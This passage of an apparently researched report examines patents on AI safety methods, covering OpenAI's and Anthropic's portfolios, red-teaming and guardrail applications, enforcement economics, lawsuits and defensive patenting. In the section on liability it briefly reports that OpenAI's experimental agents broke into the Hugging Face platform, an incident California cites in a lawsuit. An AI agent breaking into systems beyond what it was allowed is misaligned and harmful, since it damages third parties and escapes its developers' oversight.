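The text of another OpenAI patent complicates the statement that the company has none on alignment. US11983488B1 covers generating and editing text, and IPKat reproduces its claim 10 in full. In outline, the method:

1. starts with an empty prompt and one or more instructions from a user;
2. chooses settings for the model on the basis of the instructions;
3. generates text, using a setting that controls how the model picks among likely words;
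4. receives new instructions and replaces at least part of the text; and
5. optimises the model by "aligning the language model based on the output text", over one or more cycles of training.

The claim also requires the training data to include material such as labelled examples or demonstrations. OpenAI cannot use the claim to stop others from aligning models, even though this requirement closely resembles training on human feedback, because the claim also requires the text editing. A company does not infringe the claim if it aligns a model in some other setting, or if it offers the same editing feature but never trains on the results.

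The alignment step narrows the claim and makes the patent harder to enforce. Anyone can see a chatbot rewrite a paragraph on request. To prove infringement, OpenAI would also have to show that its rival had trained the model on the text it produced, and outsiders can't observe that training.

The four filings show that OpenAI has sought patents on evaluation and monitoring methods, mostly as parts of products. PatentVest is therefore wrong to suggest that OpenAI's patents do not cover safety, although it is right that none of the filings it lists presents a way of aligning a general-purpose model as the invention itself. In another passage, PatentVest says more cautiously that the patents contain "almost nothing on safety and alignment".

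### Anthropic's patents

Anthropic has far fewer patents. PatentVest counts about 17 families and says that Anthropic originally filed only about one of them. That patent, US12387036B1, was granted in August 2025 and covers an agent that operates software through its screen interface. Lumenci's *Anthropic Patent Portfolio Analysis* (2025), which covers the period up to 23 September 2025, found 61 patents and applications in 18 families and classed all but one of the 61 as acquired. The oldest families date from 2016, five years before Anthropic existed, and IBM appears in their ownership records. Lumenci sorts the whole portfolio under networking, software and computer systems.

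Even the one patent that both firms credit to Anthropic may have originated outside Anthropic. On 7 October 2025, two weeks after Lumenci's cut-off date, Anthropic received another US patent on computer-using agents, *Generation of agentic trajectories for training artificial intelligence agents to automate multimodal interface task workflows* (Zarkesh, Lukyantseva and colleagues, 2025). It claims priority from eight provisional applications, which are placeholder filings that secure an early date. Their titles include "Adept Experiments", "Adept Recorder" and "Adept Workflow Language". Adept was a start-up that built agents for office software, and the patent's background section includes the line "That is why we are starting Adept", in a passage written in the voice of one of its founders.

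Five of the eight provisional applications date from 20 March 2024, which is also the priority date that PatentVest gives for US12387036B1. The notes to The Best Practice's podcast episode *The Secret Behind Anthropic's Agentic AI Patent (Claude + Adept + Amazon)* also connect that patent to Adept. The shared date and the podcast notes make it likely, though not proven, that both patents came from Adept's work. If so, Anthropic may have no published patents on anything invented in-house.

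The October 2025 patent isn't about safety either. Its first claim covers software that intercepts each action a person takes in a program, saves what was on the screen beforehand, and translates the action into commands a machine could carry out. An agent can then learn from these pairs of screens and commands. A developer could use the same recordings to teach an agent to avoid dangerous actions, but the claim doesn't mention that use.

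As far as the public record shows, Anthropic has published its safety work without patenting it. This is roughly what one would expect from a company whose main alignment methods are hard to detect from outside and whose researchers want to publish.

### Other applicants

DeepMind applied for a patent on a continual learning method, a way of training the model itself, and the US patent office found the application eligible in 2025. This is a counterexample to PatentVest's conclusion, based on only two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, that leading AI developers leave their science unpatented. Rivals could use DeepMind's method without outsiders noticing, so the case for patenting it looks weak unless DeepMind intended to publish it anyway.

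Other applications come closer to safety. The automated red-teaming application published in July 2023 claims a way of testing models. *Systems and Methods for Generating a Guardrail Data Structure*, published on 8 January 2026, is about monitoring. It describes a guardrail shared by several users, in which a language model reads data from their chats and decides whether to move a piece of content to a different cluster. Such a system could learn from an attack on one user and protect the others.

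At least one applicant has also tried to patent a form of alignment training. A record in IP Author's *Prosecution Insights* shows the applicant arguing with a US examiner over claims on prompting a language model to generate text that includes "restricted text content". The applicant said that an earlier document, Werner, was different because its training text didn't come from prompting the model being trained. This implies that the applicant's method has a model produce undesirable text and then trains the model on it, perhaps to make it produce less. The applicant amended all 30 claims in March 2026, but the examiner still wasn't persuaded.

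Older technology companies hold many patents on neighbouring subjects. PatentVest reports that OpenAI's patents cite Microsoft's about 96 times, IBM's 76 times and Google's 70 times. The Chinese companies Baidu and ByteDance are among the ten whose patents cite OpenAI's most often. Citations show that inventions are related, but not how many are about safety. Still, OpenAI and Anthropic may not hold most of the patents that matter to a developer building a monitoring system.

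### Why the counts disagree

Even the number of patents a company owns is uncertain. For Anthropic, Lumenci gives 61 and GreyB's *Anthropic Patents* gives 39. Only 40 of Lumenci's 61 are active granted patents, and the rest include seven abandoned applications and two withdrawn ones.

Duplicates also complicate the count. PatentVest's figure of about 35 distinct OpenAI inventions seems to cover only the 49 of 69 patent families that OpenAI filed itself. Merging the self-filed families that PatentVest describes as versions of the same invention leaves about 37. The 20 acquired families cover different inventions, in chips and databases, and would add to that total.

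There is no agreed definition of a safety patent, so the number of OpenAI's safety filings depends on what counts as one. If only alignment methods count, there are none. The four families described above make up about 8% of the 49 self-filed families. Two more describe the same screen overlay with the same safety check, which brings the total to six. A broader definition might also include US12498947B2, which covers running model-written code in a sealed-off environment, and US12547480B2, which covers verifying the identity of an outside service. That would make eight, or about 16%.

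Searching a patent database doesn't reliably identify developers' safety filings. Patent offices classify inventions by technical subject, such as machine learning or user interfaces, and a safety method can fall under any of these. Keyword searches are unreliable too. OpenAI often calls its model a "generative response engine", and the titles of its filings on harmful content and personal information contain neither "safety" nor "alignment". A search for "aligning" would find the text-editing patent and could miss the content classifier.

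Every count also misses recent filings, because applications usually stay unpublished for 18 months. A patent becomes public sooner if the office grants it sooner, and OpenAI has often asked for fast decisions, so PatentVest slightly overstates the gap when it says that everything OpenAI has filed since early 2025 is still invisible. By August 2024, the US office had granted nine of the eleven OpenAI patents and applications then public, some of them within nine or ten months of filing. IPKat notes that such speed is unusual, since applicants often wait three to five years.

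Fast grants make the gap smaller for OpenAI, but not for companies that let their applications take their normal course.

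## How a patent can deter a rival from using a safety method

A patent owner who discovers that a rival is using its method still has to persuade a court to act, and most owners never sue. A patent deters a rival only if the rival expects the consequences of infringing to outweigh the value of using the safety method.

### From discovery to a lawsuit

Patent owners often learn of a use from the rival's own product and manuals. On 31 August 2026 Many Worlds 2T Innovations, which holds patents on search and recommendation, sued OpenAI in a federal court in eastern Texas. According to IPWatchdog's *OpenAI Sued Over AI Patents Covering Retrieval, Personalization and Content Generation* (2026), the complaint relies partly on OpenAI's customer settings, such as a limit on how many results a search returns. The owner of a patent on alignment training would find much less evidence of use in a rival's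 product or manuals. Regulation may help such owners a little. The law firm Steptoe warns that the EU AI Act's documentation duties can undermine secrecy, although regulators may keep some of what they receive confidential.

The owner then matches the rival's system to a claim, step by step. For example, one of the Many Worlds patents covers searching by meaning. The complaint alleges that OpenAI's software turns stored content into vectors (lists of numbers that represent its meaning), turns the user's question into another vector, compares them, and returns the content that matches best. OpenAI can defeat this argument by showing that its software skips any step the claim requires.

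Many owners next send a letter that identifies the patent and offers a licence. The law doesn't require this letter. Bloomberg Government's *Invisible AI Patent Risks Your Legal Team Is Probably Missing* explains that a company that uses a patented method is liable even if it has never heard of the patent. But a company usually becomes liable for encouraging its customers to infringe only after it learns of the patent. If a developer sells a testing tool with instructions for running a patented test, every customer who follows those instructions after the letter arrives can add to what the developer owes.

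A court can also award up to three times the damages for deliberate infringement, so patent owners try hard to show that the defendant knew about the patent. According to Mondaq's *NVIDIA AI Chips Targeted In New West Texas Complaint*, when Neural AI sued the chipmaker Nvidia in 2024, it alleged that the inventors had discussed their technology with an Nvidia executive in 2007, and that in 2016 Nvidia had discussed investing about $10 million in their company.

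If the rival doesn't pay, the owner has to decide whether to sue. AI.Law claims that it notified its competitor Eve Legal of its patent in May and June and got no reply before it sued, according to ABA Journal's *AI.Law sues competitor Eve Legal for alleged patent infringement*. In the United States, each side normally pays its own lawyers. A 2019 survey by the American Intellectual Property Law Association put the median cost of a patent case, through trial and appeal, at about $1.5 million a side when $1 million to $10 million was at stake, and about $4 million when more than $25 million was at stake. Costs in 2026 are probably higher. An owner with a $1 million claim could easily spend more than $1 million pursuing it, unless its lawyers work for a share of the winnings. A rival that knows this may ignore a demand for payment.

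### What a court can order

A court that finds infringement must award at least a reasonable royalty, which is roughly the fee the two sides would have agreed on before the infringement began. The Federal Circuit has held that the infringer's profits don't cap the award, so a rival could owe more than the safety method earned it.

The owner can also ask a court for an injunction, an order to stop using the method. This can be worth much more than a royalty. A company that has built a patented filter into its product might pay a great deal to avoid withdrawing it, even if it could have chosen a different filter cheaply at the start.

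US courts used to grant injunctions almost automatically to owners who won. In *eBay v. MercExchange* (2006), the Supreme Court ended this practice and required the owner to show that:

- it has suffered irreparable harm;
- money would not be adequate compensation;
- the balance of hardships between the two sides favours an injunction; and
- an injunction would not harm the public interest.

Since then, whether a court grants an injunction has depended heavily on who owns the patent. Christopher Seaman examined more than 200 decisions from 2006 to 2013 in *Permanent Injunctions in Patent Litigation After eBay* (2016). Assertion entities, which make money by enforcing patents rather than selling products, won injunctions in 16% of their cases, compared with about 80% for other owners. A developer therefore has more reason to fear an injunction from a direct competitor, which can show that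 it is losing customers, than from a firm that only wants fees. The risk from universities is harder to judge. The Supreme Court said in eBay that university researchers might reasonably prefer to license their inventions, and that this shouldn't automatically bar them from getting an injunction.

The public interest could matter more for a safety method than for most software. In 2009, a court in Arizona let W. L. Gore keep selling artificial blood vessels that infringed Bard's patent, because patients needed them, but ordered Gore to pay a royalty. A developer could argue that switching off a filter for bomb-making advice would endanger the public. The patent owner might answer that the developer could withdraw the whole model until it had another filter.

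The US government has been pushing for more injunctions. In June 2025, the Justice Department and the patent office told the Texas court hearing Radian Memory Systems' case against Samsung that an owner who only licenses its patents can still suffer irreparable harm. A bill in Congress, the RESTORE Patent Rights Act, would have courts presume that a patent owner who wins an infringement case should get an injunction.

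### How a rival can respond

A rival that doesn't want to pay for a licence or give up the method can try to design around the patent by dropping or changing one of the claim's steps. A developer facing a patent on filtering a model's answers might filter users' questions instead. A trivial change may not be enough, because under the "doctrine of equivalents" a substitute step can infringe if it is not substantially different from the claimed one. AI.Law alleges infringement under this doctrine against Eve Legal, as an alternative to literal infringement.

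The rival can also argue that the patent is invalid. In court, it has to prove this by clear and convincing evidence. But it can raise ineligibility at the very start of a case, before either side has spent much, and the Recentive decision has strengthened this argument. IPWatchdog considers it "virtually guaranteed" that OpenAI will make this argument against Many Worlds, whose complaint already responds to it. Some cases end quickly. MITII, a company, sued OpenAI in California over four patents, with claims that related partly to the Sora app. PatSnap's *MITII v. OpenAI* reports that the court dismissed the case after 119 days and barred MITII from bringing it again.

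A rival can also challenge a patent through inter partes review, in which judges at the patent office reconsider whether the invention was new and non-obvious. The challenger can cite only earlier patents and printed publications, but AI researchers have published a great deal. The challenger only has to show that the claim is more likely than not invalid. The office charges about $52,000, and even with lawyers' fees a review costs much less than a trial.

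The office made these reviews much harder to obtain in 2025. In June, its acting director, Coke Morgan Stewart, refused to hear a challenge by the heart-monitor company iRhythm, partly because one of the patents had been in force since 2012 and its owner had "settled expectations" about it. In October, Squires, the new director, took over from the office's judges the decision on which challenges to accept. He also proposed rules that would make challengers give up the right to argue in court that the patent lacks novelty or is obvious, and would have the office refuse a review if a court was likely to rule on the patent first. Ex parte re-examination is a cheaper alternative, but the challenger takes almost no part after filing the request.

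A rival that challenges a patent pays the whole cost, however it brings the challenge, while every other developer benefits if it wins. Each developer may therefore wait for another to challenge a bad patent on a safety method.

Finally, the rival can keep using the method and hope that the owner doesn't notice or doesn't sue. A rival with patents of its own may also be able to threaten a countersuit.

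### When a rival adopts the method

A rival will adopt a patented method if its private benefit is greater than its cheapest way of dealing with the patent:

B > min(L, W, X), where X = q × (C + p × D)

Here:

- B is the benefit to the rival itself, after the ordinary cost of running the method;
- L is the licence fee;
- W is the cost of designing around the patent, including any loss of performance;
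- X is the expected liability from using the method without permission;
- q is the chance that the owner detects the use and sues;
- C is the cost of defending the case;
- p is the chance that the rival loses; and
- D is what losing would cost, in damages and in having to replace the method.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a rival has a 50% chance of being sued. If sued, it would spend $4 million on its defence and have a 40% chance of losing $10 million. Its expected liability is 0.5 × ($4 million + 0.4 × $10 million), or $4 million. The table compares a feature that customers pay for with a safety method of equal total value. Most of the safety method's value goes to people outside the company, such as those who would otherwise be defrauded with the model's help.

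| | Profitable feature | Safety method |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit to the rival (B) | $20 million | $2 million |
| Benefit to everyone else | $0 | $18 million |
| Licence fee (L) | $3 million | $3 million |
| Cost of designing around (W) | $5 million | $5 million |
| Expected liability (X) | $4 million | $4 million |
| Rival's best choice | Buy a licence and gain $17 million | Do without the method |

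The fee is the same in both cases, but it stops the rival only from using the safety method. Society loses $20 million in benefits because of a $3 million fee that would have been just a transfer between the companies.

The owner could solve this by offering the rival a licence for $1.9 million, which would leave both of them better off. But the owner may not know how little the method is worth to the rival, and it may have to offer everyone the same price. Suppose seven developers want the method. Five would pay up to $3 million each, and the other two would pay up to $2 million each. The owner earns $15 million by charging $3 million and $14 million by charging $2 million, so it picks the higher fee, and two developers release their models without the method. An owner that competes with those developers might not want to license the method to them at any price.

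Several patents can deter a rival from using a safety method even if each owner asks for a modest fee. A developer that values a monitoring system at $2 million would pay $0.8 million to one patent owner, but would not pay that fee to each of three owners, because the total would be $2.4 million.

Designing around a patent can also leave the public worse off. Suppose the rival could build a different version of the safety method for $0.5 million, but this version works half as well. The rival's own benefit falls from $2 million to $1 million, which still exceeds the cost of building it, so the rival goes ahead. But everyone else loses $9 million of protection, which the rival has no financial reason to consider. A company that designs around a patent on a profitable feature has more reason to preserve quality, because its customers would complain.

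These results depend heavily on the chance of detection. If there were only a 5% chance that the owner would discover the use and sue, the expected liability would fall from $4 million to $0.4 million, and the rival would use the safety method without a licence. Patents are therefore more likely to deter developers from using visible monitoring tools than from using hidden alignment training. A cautious company might still avoid a method it knows is patented, even when the odds of a lawsuit are low.

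### Liability, customers and regulators

The $2 million in this example may be too low. A company that releases a dangerous model can face lawsuits, lose customers and attract regulators, so it bears some of the harm that a safety method would prevent.

States have begun to sue over missing safeguards. Texas accuses OpenAI of releasing ChatGPT without adequate guardrails and misleading consumers about its safety, according to Fox 7 Austin's *Texas sues OpenAI over ChatGPT safety claims and alleged harm to minors*. It seeks financial penalties and a court order. In November 2026 California also sued OpenAI, citing the July incident in which the company's experimental agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, accuses OpenAI of knowingly testing a dangerous product without proper oversight and safety procedures, according to the Bengali-language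 newspaper Ajker Patrika. OpenAI replied that the suit seems to single it out for a problem all the big AI labs acknowledge.

Suppose that a lawsuit like these would cost a developer $100 million, and that the patented method would cut the chance of one from 3% to 1%. This would raise the private benefit by $2 million, to $4 million, so the developer would now pay the $3 million fee. A large customer that insisted on the method could have the same effect.

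Liability probably won't lead developers to adopt every patented safety method, though. Victims may be unable to trace a harm to a particular model, and a company can't pay for a catastrophe that costs more than it owns. A developer may also satisfy a court with an older, unpatented safeguard that works less well. And if liability makes a method more valuable to developers, the patent owner can raise its fee.

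### Measured effects in other fields

Nobody appears to have measured whether patents stop companies from using AI safety methods. Two studies of other technologies examined a related question, whether patents discourage people from building on an invention, and reached different answers.

In *Patents and Cumulative Innovation* (2015), Alberto Galasso and Mark Schankerman examined about 1,350 Federal Circuit decisions on patent validity between 1983 and 2008. The court assigns judges to cases at random, and some judges strike down patents more often than others. Galasso and Schankerman used this variation to separate the effect of losing a patent from any difference in quality between the patents that were struck down and those that survived.

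After a court invalidated a patent, later patents by other inventors cited it about 50% more often than they otherwise would have. The effect appeared in computers, electronics and medical instruments, but not in drugs, chemicals or mechanical technologies. It came entirely from cases in which a large company lost a patent and small firms then built on the invention.

In *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?*, Bhaven Sampat and Heidi Williams (2019) compared human genes in successful patent applications with genes in applications that the US patent office had refused. Their second comparison used the fact that some examiners grant patents more readily than others, much as Galasso and Schankerman had used differences between judges. They measured later work by counting the scientific papers, clinical trials and diagnostic tests involving each gene. Neither comparison showed that patents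 had an important effect on later work.

The studies may have reached different results partly because they examined different patents. Those in the court study had been litigated through appeal, so they were unusually valuable and their owners were willing to enforce them. Most gene patents never led to a lawsuit. Sampat and Williams also counted a good deal of academic work, and patent owners rarely sue academics, even though US law gives researchers only a very narrow exemption. The court study counted new patents, which mostly come from companies that a lawsuit could hurt.

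How much a patent deters rivals probably also depends on the technology. A computer product can combine inventions patented by dozens of owners, and a small firm may struggle to reach a deal with each of them, while a scientist studying one gene has fewer owners to deal with.

Restrictive contracts can also discourage later work on genes. Williams (2013) found that genes first sequenced by the company Celera, which sold access to them under such contracts, attracted 20% to 30% less subsequent research and product development. Celera's restrictions lasted two years at most. A developer that keeps a safety method secret or licenses it on strict terms could similarly hold back later work without a patent.

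Patents on safety methods look more like those in the court study when a large developer enforces them against a small company that sells monitoring or testing tools. The methods are software, and a single tool may need several of them. Academic safety research is closer to the gene study, since researchers publish freely and hardly anyone has tried to stop them. But the 50% figure isn't a good estimate of how many more developers would use a safety method if it weren't patented, because both studies measured new inventions or research, and a developer can adopt a safety method without inventing anything.

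### Patent suits against AI developers

The patent lawsuits against leading AI developers so far concern how their products work in general. On 20 July 2026, the University of Tennessee Research Foundation sued Anthropic in Delaware over two patents on neural networks inspired by the brain. The foundation, a non-profit separate from the university, licenses the university's inventions, according to Brittain's corrected Reuters report. It is seeking damages and an injunction.

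The Next Web's *University of Tennessee sues Anthropic over neural network patents* relays a Bloomberg Law report that the complaint singles out Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. The features at issue include systems for scheduling background work and consolidating the agent's memory. The patents come from a laboratory that designs brain-like networks and special hardware for them, so much of the case will depend on how broadly the judge reads the claims. The complaint doesn't disclose whether the foundation offered Anthropic a licence before suing.

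Ritti (2026), in *US lawsuit against Anthropic highlights hidden value in aging AI patents*, says the foundation had never enforced these patents before and suggests that other universities may now re-examine their own. The foundation's two patents date from 2018, so the patent office's concern for "settled expectations" could make it harder for Anthropic to challenge them there.

At least one patent suit against Anthropic preceded this one, which Brittain wrote was thought to be the first. GreyB's *Yonce v. Openai, LP* lists a suit that Haden Christian Yonce filed without a lawyer in October 2025 against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI.

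On 12 November 2026, Flinn Artificial Intelligence Technologies sued Anthropic and OpenAI in Delaware, according to Playtech's *OpenAI și Anthropic, date în judecată pentru tehnologia din spatele ChatGPT* (2026). The company owns the patents of computer scientists Steven Flinn and Naomi Moneypenny. Reuters' *Anthropic et OpenAI poursuivis en justice pour violation présumée des brevets d'inventeurs* reports that the company is asserting five patents, which the inventors applied for in 2015 and 2016, and wants an unspecified amount of money. It accuses the defendants of building their businesses on its patented technology for reasoning, retrieval, memory, coding, agents and handling several kinds of media.

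None of these suits appears to target a safety method. They could still make AI development more expensive, but a fee on the whole model, unlike a fee on a safety method, doesn't change whether the method is worth adding. An injunction against an agent's memory system could affect safety more directly if the developer also relied on that system to monitor the agent.

No frontier developer appears to have sued another over a patent either. Their lawsuits tend to allege theft of trade secrets. xAI accused OpenAI of obtaining confidential information from former xAI employees, but a judge dismissed the case in June 2026, Law360 reports. OpenAI made trade-secret claims against Apple in November, according to The Insider's *OpenAI подала в суд на Apple, обвинив её в краже коммерческой тайны*.

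More specialised AI companies do use patents against direct competitors. In April 2026 Heartflow, which builds 3D models of patients' hearts, sued Cleerly, a rival founded by a former Heartflow consultant, for patent infringement (National Law Review, *Patent Infringement Lawsuit Alleges "Piracy" of AI-Driven Medical Technology*, 2026). A company whose main product is a tool for testing or monitoring AI models would have a similar reason to sue, because a rival with the same method could take its customers.

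## Defensive patenting compared with productive use

No leading AI developer appears to have sued another over a patent, possibly because each fears a countersuit. Companies that collect patents to deter or answer lawsuits are patenting defensively. Such a patent can protect its owner for 20 years even if no one ever uses the method it describes.

### Three uses of a patent

Besides defence, an owner can put the invention to work (productive use) or keep others off it (blocking).

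| | What the owner does | What a rival sees | Does the method reach more users? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Defence** | Keeps the patent in reserve and sues only if somebody sues it first | A published patent, no lawsuit, and sometimes a public promise | Only if rivals trust the owner enough to use the method |
| **Productive use** | Builds the method into a product, licenses it, or sells the patent to a company that will use it | A product or an offer of a licence | Yes, through customers and licensees |
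| **Blocking** | Refuses permission, whether or not it uses the method itself | A refusal or a threat, or nothing until the rival asks | Not through rivals, unless they find a way around the patent |

A patent holder can switch between these uses. Suppose a developer patents a way of reviewing the actions of AI agents. In 2027 it holds the patent defensively and ignores a start-up that sells a similar tool. In 2029 it sells the start-up a licence. In 2031 it launches its own monitoring product, refuses to renew the licence and threatens to sue. The start-up couldn't have predicted any of this by reading the patent, whose text stayed the same throughout.

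### How a countersuit deters

*Protecting Open Innovation* (Schultz and Urban, 2012) explains that in defensive patenting, competitors each build up a stock of patents and threaten to use it against anyone who sues them. The larger the stock, the more a lawsuit against its owner is likely to cost.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that developers A and B each sell products that infringe the other's patents. A company that sues spends $4 million on lawyers and can expect to win $10 million, for an expected gain of $6 million. The defendant loses that $10 million, spends $4 million on its own lawyers, and loses another $6 million while it changes its product, for a total loss of $20 million. The table shows the results in millions of dollars.

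| | B does not sue | B sues |
|---|---|---|
| **A does not sue** | A: 0, B: 0 | A: −20, B: +6 |
| **A sues** | A: +6, B: −20 | A: −14, B: −14 |

A would gain $6 million by suing B if B didn't sue back. But B would sue back, because that would cut its loss from $20 million to $14 million. A can foresee this, so it doesn't sue B, and B doesn't sue A for the same reason.

This peace depends on each company having time to respond. If both had to decide at the same moment, each would do better by suing, regardless of what the other did, so both would sue and lose $14 million.

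Defensive patenting depends on owning patents that could win a case. A patent on a visible monitoring tool would probably be a better threat than one on hidden alignment training.

### Where deterrence fails

An assertion entity sells nothing that could infringe a patent, so it can expect to gain its $6 million however many patents the defendant owns. Universities and their licensing arms are also hard to deter. Anthropic, for example, would probably have few grounds to countersue the University of Tennessee Research Foundation.

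A company with few products has little to fear from a countersuit either. If A sold so little that B could expect to win only $1 million from it, but B would have to spend $4 million on lawyers, B wouldn't bother to sue, and A would know this. A countersuit is a much better threat against a company like Google. As Calvin and Leung point out, Google does business in so many fields, from search to self-driving cars, that a large opponent could countersue over patents in almost any of them.

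Newcomers have the opposite problem, because they have products that rivals could sue over but no patents to countersue with. A rich company can buy patents. In 2011 Google paid $12 billion for the phone maker Motorola, and market analysts thought it mainly wanted the patents. Volunteer groups that maintain free testing tools can't afford to do this. Schultz and Urban add that such groups often have no lawyers on staff and that many members object to software patents on principle.

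Most young software companies have no patents. Stuart Graham and colleagues surveyed more than 1,300 entrepreneurs at American technology companies no more than ten years old for the 2008 Berkeley Patent Survey. About 700 of them were in software. According to a summary in Communications of the ACM, two-thirds of the software companies neither had patents nor were seeking any. The true share may be higher, since patent owners may have been more willing to answer a survey about patents.

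The software companies reported paying just under $30,000 on average for a patent. The cost of getting one was the most common reason for not patenting, and 28% of executives said it had mattered most when they last decided against it. They ranked being first to market highest among seven ways of getting ahead of competitors, and patents lowest. The companies that did seek patents mainly wanted to prevent copying and improve their reputation.

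By contrast, more than two-thirds of venture-backed software companies had patents or were seeking them. Investors may have pushed them to file or preferred companies whose inventions were easier to patent. A start-up that tests or monitors AI models is probably better able to answer a lawsuit if it has venture capital, partly because it can afford lawyers.

### What chip makers did

The best evidence that companies collect patents for protection comes from the computer chip industry. Hall and Ziedonis (2001) studied 95 American chip companies between 1979 and 1995, using 946 yearly observations, and interviewed managers at seven companies for *The patent paradox revisited*. In two earlier surveys, R&D managers in the industry had rated patents among the least effective ways to profit from an invention. Yet the industry's patents per million dollars of R&D doubled from about 0.3 in 1982 to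 0.6 in 1992.

The interviewees said American courts had become much friendlier to patent owners. Polaroid won almost $1 billion from Kodak and forced it out of the instant-camera business. Texas Instruments enforced its chip patents in court in 1985 and 1986, then charged other companies higher royalties. By the mid-1990s a new chip factory cost more than $1 billion, and one interviewee said a week's lost production could cost millions. Manufacturers feared that a court would halt their production, so they built up patents to bargain with. One manufacturer raised its patent applications from about 100 in 1993 to more than 650 in 1996 on a fairly stable research budget, mostly by patenting inventions it already had.

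The figures support what the managers said. Companies with more plant and equipment per employee had more to lose from an injunction, and they came to patent more than the others. Hall and Ziedonis followed 34 of the companies through three periods. In 1979–1983, there was no clear link between plant and equipment per employee and how much a company patented. By 1989–1993, a company with 10% more plant and equipment per employee obtained about 6% more patents, after allowing for its size and research spending.

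Companies that designed chips and paid others to make them had different motives for patenting. They mostly wanted to keep direct rivals out of small markets and attract venture capital. Design firms founded after 1982 were almost five times as likely to patent as otherwise similar companies.

A large AI developer resembles the manufacturers, since it depends on expensive data centres full of chips that soon become outdated. A company that sells one monitoring tool is more like a design firm. But injunctions are less of a threat than they were in the 1990s, because American courts have granted fewer of them since 2006. The study measured how much companies patented, so it can't show whether their inventions spread.

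### How many patents their owners use

*Used, blocking and sleeping patents* (Torrisi, Gambardella and colleagues, 2016) draws on a survey that asked inventors in 20 European countries, Israel, the United States and Japan what had become of their inventions. The survey covered applications to the European Patent Office with priority dates from 2003 to 2005. About 20% of the inventors replied, giving more than 22,000 usable answers. The main analysis covers about 8,100 granted patents and pending applications from private companies.

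| Outcome | Share |
|---|---|
| Used in a product or process, licensed, sold, or used to start a company | 60.6% |
| Unused, with blocking competitors an important reason for filing | 26.3% |
| Unused for other reasons ("sleeping") | 13.1% |

Companies used 57.6% of the inventions in their own products or processes but licensed only 6.4% to others. A company that uses its own safety method in its products protects its customers, but other developers may still be unable to adopt the method.

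Companies also wanted to block rivals with many of the patents they used. Inventors said that blocking competitors was an important reason for 67% of all the filings. If this figure and the table describe the same patents, blocking was important for about two-thirds of both the used and the unused patents. A developer that sells a product based on its patented safety method may therefore be as keen to exclude rivals as one that doesn't use its method.

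The survey gives less information about defensive patents. On a scale from 1 to 5, inventors rated pure defence 3.39 on average as a reason for patenting, compared with 3.83 for blocking competitors. But the table has no separate row for defence, and a patent held only to deter lawsuits could fall into either unused group. Torrisi and colleagues found only 17 cases in which a company filed a patent to block rivals and then cross-licensed it (let another company use it in exchange for permission to use that company's patents) without using the invention. Defensive patents could still be common, because one that deters lawsuits never has to be cross-licensed.

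Large companies left 30% of their patents unused with blocking rivals as a motive, almost twice the share for small and medium-sized companies. These figures come from inventors, who may not know what their employers intended, and cover inventions made about 20 years ago in every field of technology. They can't establish the exact share of AI safety patents that block rivals, but they give reason to doubt that it is negligible.

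### Why AI companies patent and share

Calvin and Leung asked why the biggest AI companies of 2020 collected patents while giving away much of their research. They thought fear of lawsuits explained most of the patenting. In 2013 Google's senior patent counsel, Suzanne Michel, compared building up patents to the nuclear strategy of "mutually assured destruction" and said that no company could opt out. Google and its laboratory DeepMind later said that they hold patents "defensively, not with the intent to start fights with others". In 2014 Google, Amazon and Facebook asked the US Supreme Court to invalidate most kinds of software patent, though they owned many themselves. This makes sense if they valued their patents mainly as protection against other companies' patents.

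Companies had other reasons to share. Apple, a secretive company, struggled to recruit machine-learning researchers and began letting them publish in 2017. Google gives away TensorFlow, its software for building AI models, and hopes people will pay to run their models on Google's computers.

A company can combine defensive patenting with productive use because a licence can permit some uses and forbid others. Facebook tried to change the licence for React, its free software for building web pages, so that anyone who sued it over patents would lose the right to use React, but dropped the plan when developers objected. A developer could release the code for a monitoring tool, with permission to use any patents on it, and still sue a rival that wrote its own code for the same method.

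Calvin and Leung described three ways this situation might develop, as illustrations rather than predictions. By late 2026, parts of all three had happened.

**Open research continues.** In this scenario, the large developers keep collecting patents but never use them against one another, and they compete for researchers by letting them publish. So far the developers have not used their patents this way, but OpenAI no longer publishes how it trains its main models. Calvin and Leung expected this restraint partly because they thought few AI patents would survive. At the time, the US patent office initially rejected more than 90% of AI applications, many of them as abstract ideas. The office has since become more receptive to AI patents, but the Recentive decision has made the courts less so.

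In one scenario, a large company sues over its patents, others retaliate, and developers stop publishing because a paper or a released model could help prove infringement. Calvin and Leung suggested that IBM might sue first, since it had many AI patents and its core business was struggling. But the main patent suits have come from outside the leading developers. Those developers have become more secretive, though probably more to protect their lead than to avoid patent suits.

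In a patent pool, companies license their patents to one another and often to outsiders. Eight holders of DVD patents, including Samsung and Toshiba, once offered manufacturers a single licence to use all their technology. Calvin and Leung thought that an AI pool could also set ethical conditions, such as refusing licences to makers of autonomous weapons, although competition law limits such joint refusals. By the same logic, a pool could require its members to run a particular safety test. The SAIL licence, the first shared patent licence for foundation models, is a step towards a pool.

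### Do defensive patents keep methods usable?

Supporters of defensive patenting say it leaves a method open to anyone who doesn't sue the patent holder. OpenAI has promised to use its patents only defensively. Dina Blikshteyn, a patent lawyer quoted in Haynes Boone's *Blikshteyn in Bloomberg Law* (2024), said this lets other companies use the technology as long as they don't sue OpenAI for patent infringement. A patent also stops anyone else from patenting the same method later.

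But an ordinary paper would do that too, at much less cost, and wouldn't give anyone the right to sue. Unlike a paper, a patent lets a developer countersue, which mainly benefits the developer. Other users of the method benefit only indirectly, for example if the countersuit saves a developer whose free tools they rely on.

Critics say that defensive patents add to the thicket, the mass of overlapping rights that a company has to get through before it can sell a product. If two rivals each buy 100 more patents at $30,000 apiece, each spends $3 million and is no safer from the other, while a newcomer has 200 more patents to worry about. Hall and Ziedonis called this a "patent portfolio race". Some of their interviewees said that companies negotiated licences by counting patents, because judging the value of each one was too difficult. Counting patents this way gives companies a reason to patent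 trivial inventions.

A defensive patent may also end up with an owner more willing to sue. When the web-services company Commerce One went bankrupt, 39 of its patents on basic web protocols went up for auction, and people in Silicon Valley worried about who would buy them. Nortel, a telecoms equipment maker, auctioned more than 6,000 patents while shutting down. Schultz and Urban warn that a new owner may not honour an earlier owner's promise, particularly after a bankruptcy or hostile takeover. They still think open-source developers should get patents, but license them on terms that also bind later owners.

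Owners of defensive patents can also decide later to charge for licences. Managers at several of the chip companies told Hall and Ziedonis that once they had enough patents, they planned to charge for licences as aggressively as Texas Instruments did.

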